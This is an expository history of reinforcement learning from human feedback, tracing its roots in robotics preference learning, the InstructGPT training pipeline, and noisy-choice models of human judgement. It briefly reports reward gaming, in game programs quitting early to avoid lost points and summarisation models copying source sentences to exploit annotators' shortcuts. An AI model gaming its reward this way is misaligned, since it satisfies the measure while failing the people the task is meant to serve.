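# How robotics preference-learning research shaped reinforcement learning from human feedback

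## Learning a goal from people instead of writing it down

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI system toward a goal that nobody has written down as a formula. People judge samples of the system's behaviour, a second program learns to predict their judgements, and the system is then trained to behave in ways that the second program scores highly. RLHF is best known for its use on language models, the programs behind chatbots. In 2022 OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, which continued whatever text a person typed, into InstructGPT, which was trained to follow the person's instructions.

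RLHF is older than the chatbots trained with it, and accounts of its origin differ. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trace it to work on simple simulated robots and Atari video games in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced InstructGPT. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces it more broadly to economics, philosophy and optimal control (the mathematics of steering machines). Researchers who worked with physical robots also have a claim to its origin. They had spent years studying how a machine can learn what the person next to it wants, and several of their solutions closely resemble parts of RLHF.

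### A cup, a laptop and a robot arm

Suppose a robot arm has to carry a cup of coffee across a desk, and the owner of an open laptop on the desk wants the arm to go around it. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) set up this task with ten volunteers and a seven-jointed arm in *Physical Interaction as Communication*. The arm headed straight over the laptop, and the volunteers pushed it clear by hand.

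At each instant the arm is in a *state* (its joint angles and the positions of the cup and laptop) and takes an *action* (a command to its motors). The sequence of states and actions from pick-up to put-down is a *trajectory*. A *policy* is the rule the arm uses to choose its action in each state. A *reward function* assigns each behaviour a number that measures how good it is, and *reinforcement learning* searches by trial and error for a policy whose trajectories get a high total reward on average.

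Somebody has to supply the reward function. The traditional way in robotics is to list the aspects of the task that matter, which roboticists call features, and to give each one a weight:

R(τ) = θ₁Φ₁(τ) + θ₂Φ₂(τ) + … + θₙΦₙ(τ)

Here τ is a trajectory. Each Φ measures one feature along it, such as its length or how much of it lies above the laptop. The corresponding θ sets how much that feature counts, and is negative for features to avoid.

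An invented example shows how sensitive the arm's behaviour is to the weights. The direct path is 1 metre long, with 0.3 metres of it above the laptop, and the detour is 1.4 metres long. If the designer deducts one point per metre travelled and one more per metre above the laptop, the direct path scores −1.3 and the detour −1.4, so the arm passes over the keyboard. Raising the laptop deduction to two points per metre changes the scores to −1.6 and −1.4, so the arm takes the detour. The behaviour changes at a weight of about 1.33, and a designer who has not yet watched the arm move has little reason to choose a weight above that value rather than below it.

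Missing features do more damage, because no choice of weights can make up for them. In the other tasks that Losey and colleagues ran, the arm did not keep the cup upright, or carried it so high that a slip might have broken it. Each omission is obvious in hindsight. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues think that for most real tasks nobody, not even an expert designer, can list every relevant feature in advance. Researchers are still working on this problem. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a similar arm carries a fragile ceramic cup, and a language model marks which of eight candidate features, such as the distance to the laptop, the tilt of the cup and the distance to a fork, a typical person would consider necessary.

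A reward formula that is only roughly right can also fail, because reinforcement learning will settle on whatever behavior the formula rewards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions game-playing programs that quit a game early to avoid losing points. For some tasks, it is hard to see how to start writing a formula at all. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of getting a robot to scramble an egg, where the designer would have to define a good scrambled egg in terms of the robot's sensor readings.

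### Working backwards from a demonstration

One remedy is to have a person show the arm what to do. The system can then copy the movements, or it can use *inverse reinforcement learning*, which works backwards from the movements to a reward function under which they would have been the best choice. Inferring the reward helps when circumstances change, because a copied policy, as Bobu and colleagues point out, records what the person did in each situation but not why. If the laptop is moved to the other side of the desk, the copied movements are useless, while a penalty for passing over laptops still works.

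A demonstration can fit many reward functions. Someone who steers the cup around the laptop may care about the laptop, but a person who likes curved paths, or who happened to be keeping the cup upright, could make the same movement. Using a short list of hand-picked features limits the possible explanations. Bobu and colleagues note that the more recent alternative, in which a neural network learns the reward from the raw state without such a list, allows so many explanations that telling them apart requires a large and varied set of demonstrations.

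Demonstrations also require someone who can perform the task, and most people lack the skill to steer seven joints at once. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) describes a direct test with two versions of a robot. One learned by inverse reinforcement learning from five demonstrations, and the other learned from a single demonstration plus 15 questions in which the user chose between trajectories. The second version did better at the task, and several users complained about demonstrating; one wrote, "I had a hard time controlling the robot". The experimenters had picked the numbers of demonstrations and questions so that a simulated user would teach both versions about equally well, so much of the gap probably came from the poor quality of real people's demonstrations.

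Kaufmann and colleagues add two limits of learning from demonstrations that better controls would not remove. The system struggles to outperform the demonstrator, and people often don't demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

Judging a behaviour is easier than performing it. Christiano and colleagues designed their method for tasks where a person can recognise the right behaviour but cannot produce it, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a body quite unlike a human one. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, describe a program that learned from its trainers' ongoing feedback on its actions and became better at the task than they were. Roboticists also tried methods that fall between judging and performing. In *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016),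 users of two large robots, PR2 and Baxter, only had to make small, successive improvements to a proposed trajectory rather than supply an expert one.

Each judgement carries little information. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, 2019) calls learning from comparisons alone very inefficient, because the system has to recover a continuous function of many variables from answers that each pick one of two options. Making judgements easy to collect, or choosing questions well, therefore matters a good deal.

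### The standard procedure for language models

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far, and it writes by drawing one token after another. It is first trained on a very large body of text, which makes it good at continuing text but not necessarily at doing what a user asks. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls this an objective mismatch. The obvious fix is to train directly on the user's objective, but as with the scrambled egg, that objective can be hard to write down. For example, a user may ask for something funny, and nobody has a formula for that.

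The procedure that became standard has four steps. The figures are those of Ouyang and colleagues for InstructGPT.

1. **Supervised training on example answers.** A team of about 40 contractors wrote model answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. In robot terms these answers are demonstrations, and the model copies them.
2. **Collecting comparisons.** For some 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred member.
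3. **Fitting a reward model.** A neural network takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Training raises the number for the preferred answer of each pair relative to the other, on the assumption that the gap between the two sets the odds of the human choice.
4. **Optimising the policy.** The language model answers about 31,000 prompts for which there are no human labels, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, shifts the language model's probabilities toward answers that score well.

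Developers can repeat the last three steps with new comparisons of the improved model's answers. The contractors preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. A separate group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, which suggests that the model had not merely picked up the tastes of the people who trained it.

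In the fourth step, training looks for the policy π that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The symbols stand for these things:

- x is a prompt, which the training program draws from a collection of prompts, and y is the answer that the model gives to it.
- r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that answer.
- E means the average over many prompts and answers, so E[ r(x, y) ] is the expected reward.
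- π is the language model in training, and π₀ is a frozen copy of the model as it was when this step began.
- KL(π ‖ π₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise.
- β sets the price of moving away. It has nothing to do with the rationality coefficient in models of human choice, for which researchers use the same letter.

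The subtracted term is the *KL penalty*, which keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are meaningful. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an earlier application of the method to text, gives the training reward for a single answer as r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ), where r(x, y) is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the new model gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the old model. If the new model is ten times as likely as the old one to give a certain answer, the logarithm is about 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the answer loses 0.23 points. The answer needs at least that much reward from the reward model to offset the penalty. The final version of InstructGPT added a term that rewarded the model for continuing to predict ordinary text well, because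 training without it had lowered scores on some standard language tests.

Learning the reward from people does not make it safe to maximise. Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 human judgements to train models to summarise articles, but the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source. They called these models "smart copiers". They had told annotators to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and suspected that some annotators used copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate.

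### From robot terms to language terms

Nearly every term from the cup example has a counterpart in text. Chaudhari and colleagues work out the technical counterparts, including the reward. The last row of the table extends the comparison to the people.

| Robot arm | Language model |
|---|---|
| Initial state: cup in the gripper, laptop on the desk | Prompt |
| State partway through the task | Prompt plus the text written so far |
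| Action: a command to the motors | The next token |
| Trajectory | The complete answer, read together with its prompt |
| Policy: the rule that picks the motor commands | The language model itself |
| Reward function, often a weighted sum of features | Reward model, a neural network that scores the whole answer |
| User, who wants the cup kept away from the laptop | Annotator, who compares answers for pay |

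Training a language model only partly resembles training a robot. A robot arm's next state depends on how the physical world responds to its movements, whereas a language model's next state is just the old text plus one token. In practice, as Lambert explains, RLHF usually treats the whole answer as one action with one score, which removes most of the step-by-step planning that reinforcement learning was built for. The language model also starts this training with a great deal of ability, while the classical learner starts from random behaviour.

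The largest difference, which the bottom row does not show, is whether the person giving feedback is also the person the system should serve. The person who pushes the robot arm away is. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that most of their prompts came from users other than the annotators, who could only guess from each prompt what its writer had wanted.

A table like this cannot show whether one field borrowed from the other, since two groups with the same problem may well reach the same solution separately. Finding out requires tracing which parts of RLHF came from robotics, which came from other fields, and which parts of the robotics work language model developers dropped because text did not need them or because they cost too much. Two parts are clearly gone already, the short list of readable features and the single user with a goal of their own.

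### RLHF in present-day training

By 2026, RLHF is one part of a longer training process. Lambert describes the openly documented Tülu 3 recipe, which trains a model first on about a million example answers, then on about a million preference pairs, and finally through reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as math problems. DeepSeek R1, a model that works through problems at length before answering, does most of its reinforcement learning on such tasks. Its recipe adds reward models for general preferences at the end.

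AI systems have also taken over some of the judging. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), a language model grades answers against a list of written criteria, and its grades serve as the training reward. The researchers trained this grader on the median marks of several stronger models. Developers still use preference data, and Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists it among the material for reinforcement learning. According to Lambert, no one outside the companies that train the latest models knows how much of their preference data comes from people and how much from other models.

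## Which research lines led to RLHF, and who drew on whom

Several research groups had trained machines on human judgements before June 2017, when Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published the paper that later work often cites as the start of RLHF. Histories of the method start at different points. Lambert begins with TAMER, a 2009 system in which a person scores a program's actions as it performs them. Kaufmann and colleagues treat TAMER as a separate approach and begin in 2011 with preference-based reinforcement learning, in which people choose the better behaviour instead of giving scores. In a short 2023 talk, *Optimized Misalignment*, Dragan pointed to comparison experiments from her own circle of roboticists at the University of California, Berkeley.

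Some of these historians worked on the research they describe. Eyke Hüllermeier, one of Kaufmann's co-authors, helped develop preference-based reinforcement learning, and Dragan co-wrote the Berkeley work she mentioned. Their accounts may still be right, but their involvement is a reason to check those accounts against what each group had built by 2017 and against the credits Christiano and colleagues gave.

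### Rankings in place of scores

Preference-based reinforcement learning began as a response to the difficulty of choosing numerical rewards. A program that plans cancer treatment should put avoiding a patient's death above everything else, but standard algorithms can't handle an infinite penalty, so the designer has to pick a finite one. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) lists this among the problems that preferences avoid, since a person can say that one outcome is worse than another without saying by how much. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, two groups independently proposed preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011.

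In Germany, Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and two others used label ranking, a technique that learns to put a set of options in order, to rank the actions available in a given state (*Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2012). The program tried each action in simulation, then followed its current policy to the end of the run. This first version derived its preferences between actions from the scores of those runs, without human input.

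The other group, at the Université Paris-Sud, had robots in mind from the start. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, wanted to train swarms of small robots. The designer of a swarm knows what the whole swarm should do but not what reward to give each robot, and cannot demonstrate the behaviour either. An expert can still watch and say which attempt was better. Their procedure repeats three steps:

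1. The robot carries out a policy while the expert watches.
2. The expert ranks this run against the best run so far.
3. The robot updates its estimate of what the expert likes and searches for a policy that should do better.

To estimate a run's value, the program measures the share of time the robot spent in each of a set of sensor-and-motor patterns. A clustering program finds these patterns in the robot's data, so nobody has to list them in advance. The estimated value is a weighted sum of these shares, like the reward of the cup-carrying arm. In the group's original 2011 version, the program looked for the smallest weights that gave each run the expert preferred a score at least one point higher than the run it beat, with a penalty for any ranking it could not satisfy.

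A hypothetical robot has only two patterns, pushing against a wall and crossing open floor. Its first run is 70% wall and 30% floor, its second is 20% wall and 80% floor, and the expert prefers the second. The smallest weights that put the second run one point ahead are −1 for the wall and +1 for the floor, which give the runs scores of −0.4 and 0.6. A policy that spent only 10% of its time at the wall would score 0.8, so after one answer from the expert, the robot should try that policy next.

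APRIL improved the choice of what to show the expert with a criterion from research on online recommendation, where a system must learn a shopper's taste from a few choices. Akrour and colleagues tested it on a simulated car that must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and on a simulated cancer treatment. About two dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy for each. Wirth and colleagues note that tests on standard problems of this kind usually derived the preferences from known scores. The rankings were therefore probably less noisy than a person's would have been.

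The Paris group later worked with real robots. In *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag trained an e-puck, a palm-sized wheeled robot. In *Programming by Feedback* (2014), Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues used preferences to program Nao, a small humanoid, and allowed for users who answer inconsistently.

In 2012 Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli proposed having experts compare short stretches of behaviour rather than whole runs, which are tedious to watch and easier to misjudge. Their method assumed that the experimenter could start the system in any chosen state, so that both stretches began from the same place and showed something interesting. It kept a probability distribution over possible target policies and updated it after each answer. They tested the method under nearly ideal conditions, with answers from a simulated judge that behaved exactly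 as the method assumed.

By 2017 this line of work had spread well beyond simulated cars. Wirth and colleagues found that most of its practical applications were in robot teaching and board games. In one, a robot arm learned to hand a bottle to people who were sitting, walking or running, using those people's comparisons and ratings. In another, a chess program learned from the comments in annotated games, and its best results required 2.12 million preferences, compared with 5 to 40 for the usual toy problems. A 2012 system by Hiroaki Sugiyama and colleagues learned from preferences derived from numerical ratings of dialogue. Preference learning was therefore applied to language before modern chatbots, although Sugiyama's system was nothing like a modern language model.

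One of the closest forerunners of RLHF also came from this line of research. In *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016) estimated a reward function from comparisons of trajectories and passed it to a reinforcement learning algorithm that needed no model of its environment. Replacing their simpler functions with neural networks gives most of the 2017 RLHF method.

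### Praise and scolding while the machine acts

Other researchers had people train a machine the way one trains a dog, with praise and scolding as it acts. Treating each signal as an ordinary reward and having the program maximise the total tends to go wrong. A trainer who praises each good step can teach the program to do something praiseworthy, undo it and do it again, because each repetition adds to the total.

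TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009 and first tested on Tetris and Mountain Car, avoids these loops. It learns to predict how the trainer would score each action in each state, then takes the action with the highest predicted score, without adding up future scores. This predictor is a learned reward model, which helps explain why Lambert starts with TAMER.

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues suspected that TAMER and similar systems were wrong to treat a person's feedback on an action as depending only on the action and the situation. To test this, they paid online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square by the shortest route that avoided green squares. The workers scored every step from −50 to 50, on a scale with labels ranging from a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

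Workers' feedback depended on whether the dog was improving. The experimenters had scripted its behaviour. For the first two rounds it walked straight through the green squares, took a safe detour or took the best route, depending on the worker's group. In the third round every dog took the safe detour. Workers whose dog had been walking through the green squares gave the first step of the detour an average score of 9.8. The average was −18.3 among workers whose dog had already been taking the detour and −10.8 among those whose dog had been taking the best route.

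COACH, the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this finding, treats feedback as an estimate of the *advantage* of an action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action a in state s and carries on as usual afterwards, and V(s) is the total it can expect if it carries on as usual from state s. Praise directly raises the probability of the action and scolding lowers it, without a reward model. As a good action becomes habitual, its advantage shrinks towards zero, so the trainer can stop praising it without harm. TAMER cannot handle this well, and MacGlashan and colleagues describe a case where it could unlearn a behaviour as praise tailed off.

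Researchers used COACH to train five behaviours on a TurtleBot, a low wheeled robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds from camera images. People take between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds to react, and the robot makes another 6 to 24 decisions in that time, so COACH credits each feedback signal to an earlier decision.

Christiano and colleagues rejected live training methods such as COACH, which learn only while somebody is watching, because an Atari game can take thousands of hours of play to learn. They say that TAMER, like their method, learns a reward function but had worked only in much simpler settings. RLHF drew less on this line of research than Lambert's starting point might suggest. The dog experiment is still relevant because it gives a reason to distrust absolute scores, which shift with whatever the judge has recently been watching. A comparison at least shows the judge both options.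 Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons for a more practical reason, which was that people found them easier to give than scores in some tasks.

### Two groups of roboticists

In 2014 Christian Daniel and colleagues, in a group led by the roboticist Jan Peters at Darmstadt, trained a robot to grasp objects. Nobody had a dependable formula for a good grasp, so a person rated some of the attempts produced by the robot's policy, and a learned reward function rated the rest. The system chose which attempts to show the person based on what it was currently learning. This is recognisably the same loop as in RLHF, although the person gave numerical ratings rather than comparisons.

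Darmstadt was also Fürnkranz's university. By 2017 Akrour had moved there from Paris and had co-written the survey of preference-based methods with Wirth, Gerhard Neumann and Fürnkranz. Many of the same people worked on both preference-based reinforcement learning and robotics, so it makes little sense to treat the two fields as competing origins of RLHF.

Berkeley's researchers came from human-robot interaction, which studies people as closely as robots. In her 2023 talk, Dragan said that roboticists had treated the reward function as something that "falls from the sky". Working in human-robot interaction, she came to see it as something in a person's head that the robot never observes, so whatever the person does or says is evidence about it. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and others turned this view into *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, a game in which a person knows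 the reward, a robot does not, and both are scored by it.

Dorsa Sadigh applied the same view to comparisons. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), by Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, a person chooses between two trajectories of a simulated car, and the system designs each pair so that the answer will rule out as many reward functions as possible. The researchers tested this method, Berkeley's best known for learning from comparisons, in simulation and then with people. They write that they built on label ranking, which came from outside robotics. Fürnkranz had already brought this branch of preference learning into reinforcement learning.

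### Whom the 2017 paper credits

Christiano and colleagues are unusually specific about their debts. This is what they say about the work described so far:

| Earlier work | What it has in common with the 2017 method | How close they call it |
|---|---|---|
| Akrour and colleagues, 2012 and 2014 | Learning a reward from preferences and optimising it | The same basic approach |
| Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012 | Asking people to compare short stretches of behaviour | Follows it closely |
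| Daniel and colleagues, 2014 | Choosing questions by how uncertain the reward estimate is | Similar |
| TAMER and COACH | Learning from the feedback of real people | Less similar |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016 | The person knows the reward and the machine does not | Their method "could also be seen" as an instance |

The bottom row is the only direct credit to Berkeley's human-robot interaction research, and it is a minor one, because the system could be built without the game but not without the ideas in the top two rows. Of the 27 works that Christiano and colleagues cite in their discussion of related research, 12 are about reinforcement learning from ratings, rankings or preferences. They do not cite Sadigh and colleagues, whose paper appeared a month later.

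Christiano and colleagues claim scale as their own contribution. Akrour's tasks had at most four degrees of freedom (independent ways to move) or a small number of discrete states, and their rewards were weighted sums of features. Christiano and colleagues describe those features as hand-coded, although the method in *APRIL* finds them by clustering. They used neural networks for both the reward and the policy, and their tasks were simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and Atari games with only images as input. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour, but this took less than ten times as much human time because people compared clips of one or two seconds instead of whole runs.

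Christiano wanted the project to show that the basic method of training AI systems on people's evaluations of their actions worked, so that people would take an interest in harder problems, such as judging behaviour that a person cannot easily evaluate. His reasons had little to do with robots. He had been writing about the method since 2015 and saw it as the simplest plausible way to make a powerful system do what people want, but most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought that human evaluations cost too much for it to be practical. He considered using simulated feedback, but Dario Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing.

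The simulated robots in the 2017 paper were a convenient test bed, and language was the planned next step. By the middle of that year, Christiano and Alec Radford had tried the method on a small language model, but the results did not look good enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI at about the same time, started a larger team on the problem in 2018, and its first results on text came out in 2019. The people who had scaled the method up on simulated robots also brought it to language models, so the move did not depend on robotics researchers.

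Inverse reinforcement learning, roboticists' older method for inferring a reward, mostly dropped out of the research that led to RLHF. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) remark that papers on RLHF seldom mention it, although learning a reward from behaviour and learning one from judgements are closely related problems. They attribute this to the engineering path by which a stable version of RLHF emerged. The 2017 paper discusses inverse reinforcement learning but sets it aside because it needs demonstrations.

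### Dragan's claim

In a talk of a few minutes in December 2023, Dragan said that in 2015 and 2016 Sadigh was asking people which of two behaviours was better and learning a reward function from the answers, and that this "later, became known as RLHF". The remark was one sentence, so it would be unfair to read it as a considered history. It could mean either that the Berkeley work was an early example of the technique or that RLHF grew out of it.

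The claim is accurate as a description of the technique. Sadigh's system learned a reward function from people's comparisons, and a paper published in July 2017 could well rest on work from 2015 and 2016. Kaufmann and colleagues trace the term RLHF to later papers, from 2021 and 2022, and say it first referred to the same idea as preference-based reinforcement learning. By that definition, though, Akrour's work from 2011 and 2012 also "became known as RLHF", and has the better claim to priority.

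The evidence that the 2017 paper drew on the Berkeley work is much weaker. Christiano had begun writing on the subject by 2015, his paper appeared before Sadigh's, and it credits other work for its algorithm. Dragan's own group had also given a more modest account in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020). They say that most work on comparisons belongs to preference-based reinforcement learning, where the robot may learn a policy without recovering a reward. They then describe a sequence of methods that do recover one. An early method combined a probabilistic model of human choice with questions that the system selected for itself. The next built its questions from scratch, as Sadigh and colleagues did, and another introduced neural networks as reward functions, which fits Christiano and colleagues. That sequence groups the Berkeley work with the 2017 paper, but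 it does not show that either came from the other. The simplest explanation is that both grew out of earlier research on learning from preferences at about the same time.

Language-model researchers now credit the Berkeley work for a narrower contribution, its early research on choosing which questions to ask people. In *COACT*, Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026) try to spend a limited budget for human labels on the answers where a label will help most. For the early history of that idea, they cite Sadigh's 2017 paper and a 2018 follow-up by Erdem Bıyık and Sadigh, but not *APRIL*, which actively chose its questions five years before the 2017 paper.

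### Researchers who changed fields

Citations don't record the experience researchers bring from one job to the next. Dragan is the clearest case of a move from human-robot interaction to language models. When she gave her 2023 talk, she had been a professor at Berkeley for eight years and was taking leave to direct AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. In *What to optimize for*, an invited talk at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025, she described a career that ran from the motion of a robot arm, through virtual assistants and self-driving cars, to Google's Gemini models. She said that throughout it she had been more interested in what a system should optimise than in how. Her experience may well affect how Gemini is trained, but it cannot explain where RLHF came from, because OpenAI had been using RLHF to train InstructGPT's successors for more than a year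 by the time she moved.

John Schulman, who moved much earlier, worked on robot control as a doctoral student at Berkeley. In 2015 he and his colleagues published trust region policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far a policy can change in one update. He helped found OpenAI at the end of that year. Christiano and colleagues used the algorithm for their simulated robots, and OpenAI later trained InstructGPT with its simpler successor, proximal policy optimisation, which Schulman had developed there. A piece of robotics research did therefore reach language models through one person's career, but it was a method for optimising a reward, not for learning one from people. This agrees with Lambert and colleagues, who trace RLHF's optimisation methods to control theory.

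A third connection is at Stanford, where Chelsea Finn leads a robot-learning group. In 2023 Finn, several members of her group and two other Stanford professors introduced *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Finn had worked on inverse reinforcement learning for robots, and Christiano and colleagues cite her 2016 paper on it as part of the trend that theirs belonged to. The starting point for direct preference optimisation, however, was the reward model and KL penalty that language-model developers were already using, so its authors' careers are weak evidence that the idea came from robotics.

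### Shared ancestors in psychology and economics

Both RLHF and robotics borrowed from older research a rule that relates the odds of a person's choice to the difference between two rewards, so some of their resemblance doesn't depend on contact between the fields. Christiano and colleagues took the rule from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published a model of paired comparisons in 1952, and from the choice rule of the psychologists Duncan Luce and Roger Shepard. They liken it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

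In 2014, Akrour and colleagues also discussed the rule of the psychologists Luce and Shepard as one of two common ways to model a user's mistakes, but they chose a third that they found easier to interpret. Jeon and colleagues, who use the rule to describe everything from demonstrations to pressing a robot's off switch, note that it was already widespread in psychology, economics and AI. A language-model paper and a robotics paper with the same equation for human choice may therefore have taken it from older work independently of each other.

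Preference-based reinforcement learning was also related to research outside robotics. Akrour and colleagues trace interactive optimisation, in which a program revises its proposed solutions based on a person's judgments, to a 2007 system by Eric Brochu and colleagues that helped people find the right look for a computer-generated image. No formula captured what looked right, so users ranked pairs of renderings. Researchers training language models to write good summaries faced a similar problem in 2019.

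### From language models back to robots

Ideas now also move from language-model training to robotics, though it is not always clear who is borrowing. In *PAWS* (2026), Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, including Neumann, who helped to write the 2017 survey, train simulated robot arms and walking robots from comparisons. They discuss direct preference optimisation and the KL penalty of language-model training alongside robot methods, and their own method also limits how far a policy can move from its data. However, they take that limit from a 2010 policy-search method, which came years before anyone fine-tuned a language model this way. They address an old problem in control, where a person judges a whole stretch of movement and the program has to work out which moments led to the judgment. PAWS scores and updates whole stretches instead, and it beat the established methods in their tests,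 where the comparisons came from a program that knew the true scores. Some roboticists have mixed feelings about a different import, learning from enormous datasets collected in advance. In *Human-Interactive Robot Learning* (2025), Baraka, Idrees and colleagues warn that the search for a general-purpose robot built on such data is pushing aside research in which a person teaches a robot face to face.

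## The noisy-choice model of the human

To learn a reward function from people's choices, a system needs an assumption about how those choices depend on the reward. In both robotics and language-model training, researchers usually assume that people tend to pick the better option and make more mistakes when the options are close in value. If the system instead assumed that people always pick the better option, a single mistake would permanently rule out the correct reward function.

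### From rewards to probabilities

A *Boltzmann-rational* chooser picks option c from a set of options C with probability

P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

Here r(c) is the reward of option c, and the sum runs over every option c′ in C so that the probabilities add up to one. The *rationality coefficient* β sets how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows, the probability of choosing the option with the highest reward approaches one. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that the model's name comes from a distribution of the same form in statistical mechanics.

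With only two options, A and B, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(β · r(A)) gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [r(A) − r(B)])) = σ(β · [r(A) − r(B)])

where σ(z) is shorthand for 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). This is the *Bradley-Terry model*, in which only the difference between the rewards matters. It gives these chances of picking the better option:

| | Reward gap 0 | Reward gap 1 | Reward gap 2 |
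|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 50% | 62% | 73% |
| β = 1 | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| β = 2 | 50% | 88% | 98% |

In the coffee-cup example, a penalty of two points per metre above the laptop put the detour 0.2 points ahead of the direct path. A person with β = 1 would choose the detour 55% of the time, and one with β = 10 would choose it 88%.

The same percentages recur in the table because the formula depends only on β multiplied by the gap. Someone who picks the better option 73% of the time may have a β of 1 and see a gap of 1, or have a β of 0.5 and see a gap of 2. More comparisons cannot distinguish these cases, because β multiplies every gap equally, so comparisons determine only the product of β and the reward. They also cannot determine the reward's zero point, because adding the same number to every reward leaves every gap unchanged.

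### Chess players, flavours and buses

The two-option formula predates machine learning. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published it in the late 1920s to rate chess players, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023). Shepard used a similar rule in 1957 to model how people generalise from one stimulus to another.

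In 1959, Luce derived the version for any number of options from the condition that adding or removing options must not change the relative odds of the others. This condition is now called Luce's choice axiom. Suppose a customer picks vanilla 60% of the time, chocolate 30% and mint 10%. If the shop runs out of mint, vanilla must still be twice as likely as chocolate, so the chances become 67% and 33%. Choices meet this condition exactly when each option has a positive strength and its probability is its share of the total strength. Writing each strength as exp(β · r) gives the Boltzmann formula.

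Any positive number can be written as an exponential, so that last step restricts the model only once r is given a specific form. If r is a weighted sum of features, for example, then shortening the part of a path above the laptop by ten centimetres must improve the path's odds by the same factor whether the path is long or short.

The formula also forces preferences into a single consistent order. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the reward gaps add up, and the formula implies that they prefer A to C 88% of the time. No set of rewards can reproduce a cycle like rock-paper-scissors. As *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes, n options have n(n − 1)/2 pairwise probabilities, but the model has only n − 1 free parameters to fit them. Ten answers to a prompt, for example, have 45 pairwise probabilities, which the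 model has to fit with 9 parameters.

In 1960, the economist Gérard Debreu raised an objection to Luce's axiom. In the best-known version, a commuter is equally likely to drive or take a red bus, and the city then adds a blue bus that differs only in colour. The axiom requires the odds between the car and the red bus to stay even, so the chance of driving drops from a half to a third, even though the new bus gives the commuter no reason to drive less.

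This problem is worse in robotics, because a robot arm can follow infinitely many paths and most of them are nearly identical to others. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two equally good paths around an obstacle, one on the left and one on the right. Adding two near-copies of the right-hand path cuts the predicted chance of going left from 50% to 25%. In the paper's experiment, people's choices changed much less.

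### Reading a reward from behaviour

In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the exponential rule to demonstrations. Since a demonstration usually fits many reward functions, they computed a probability for each instead of settling on one:

P(R | demonstration) ∝ P(R) · exp(α · [Q*(s₁, a₁) + Q*(s₂, a₂) + …])

P(R) is the probability of reward function R before the demonstration. Q*(s, a) is the total reward under R from taking action a in state s and acting perfectly from then on. The coefficient α plays the role of β, and Ramachandran and Amir describe it as the degree of confidence in the demonstrator. The result is a *posterior*, the probability distribution over reward functions given the demonstration.

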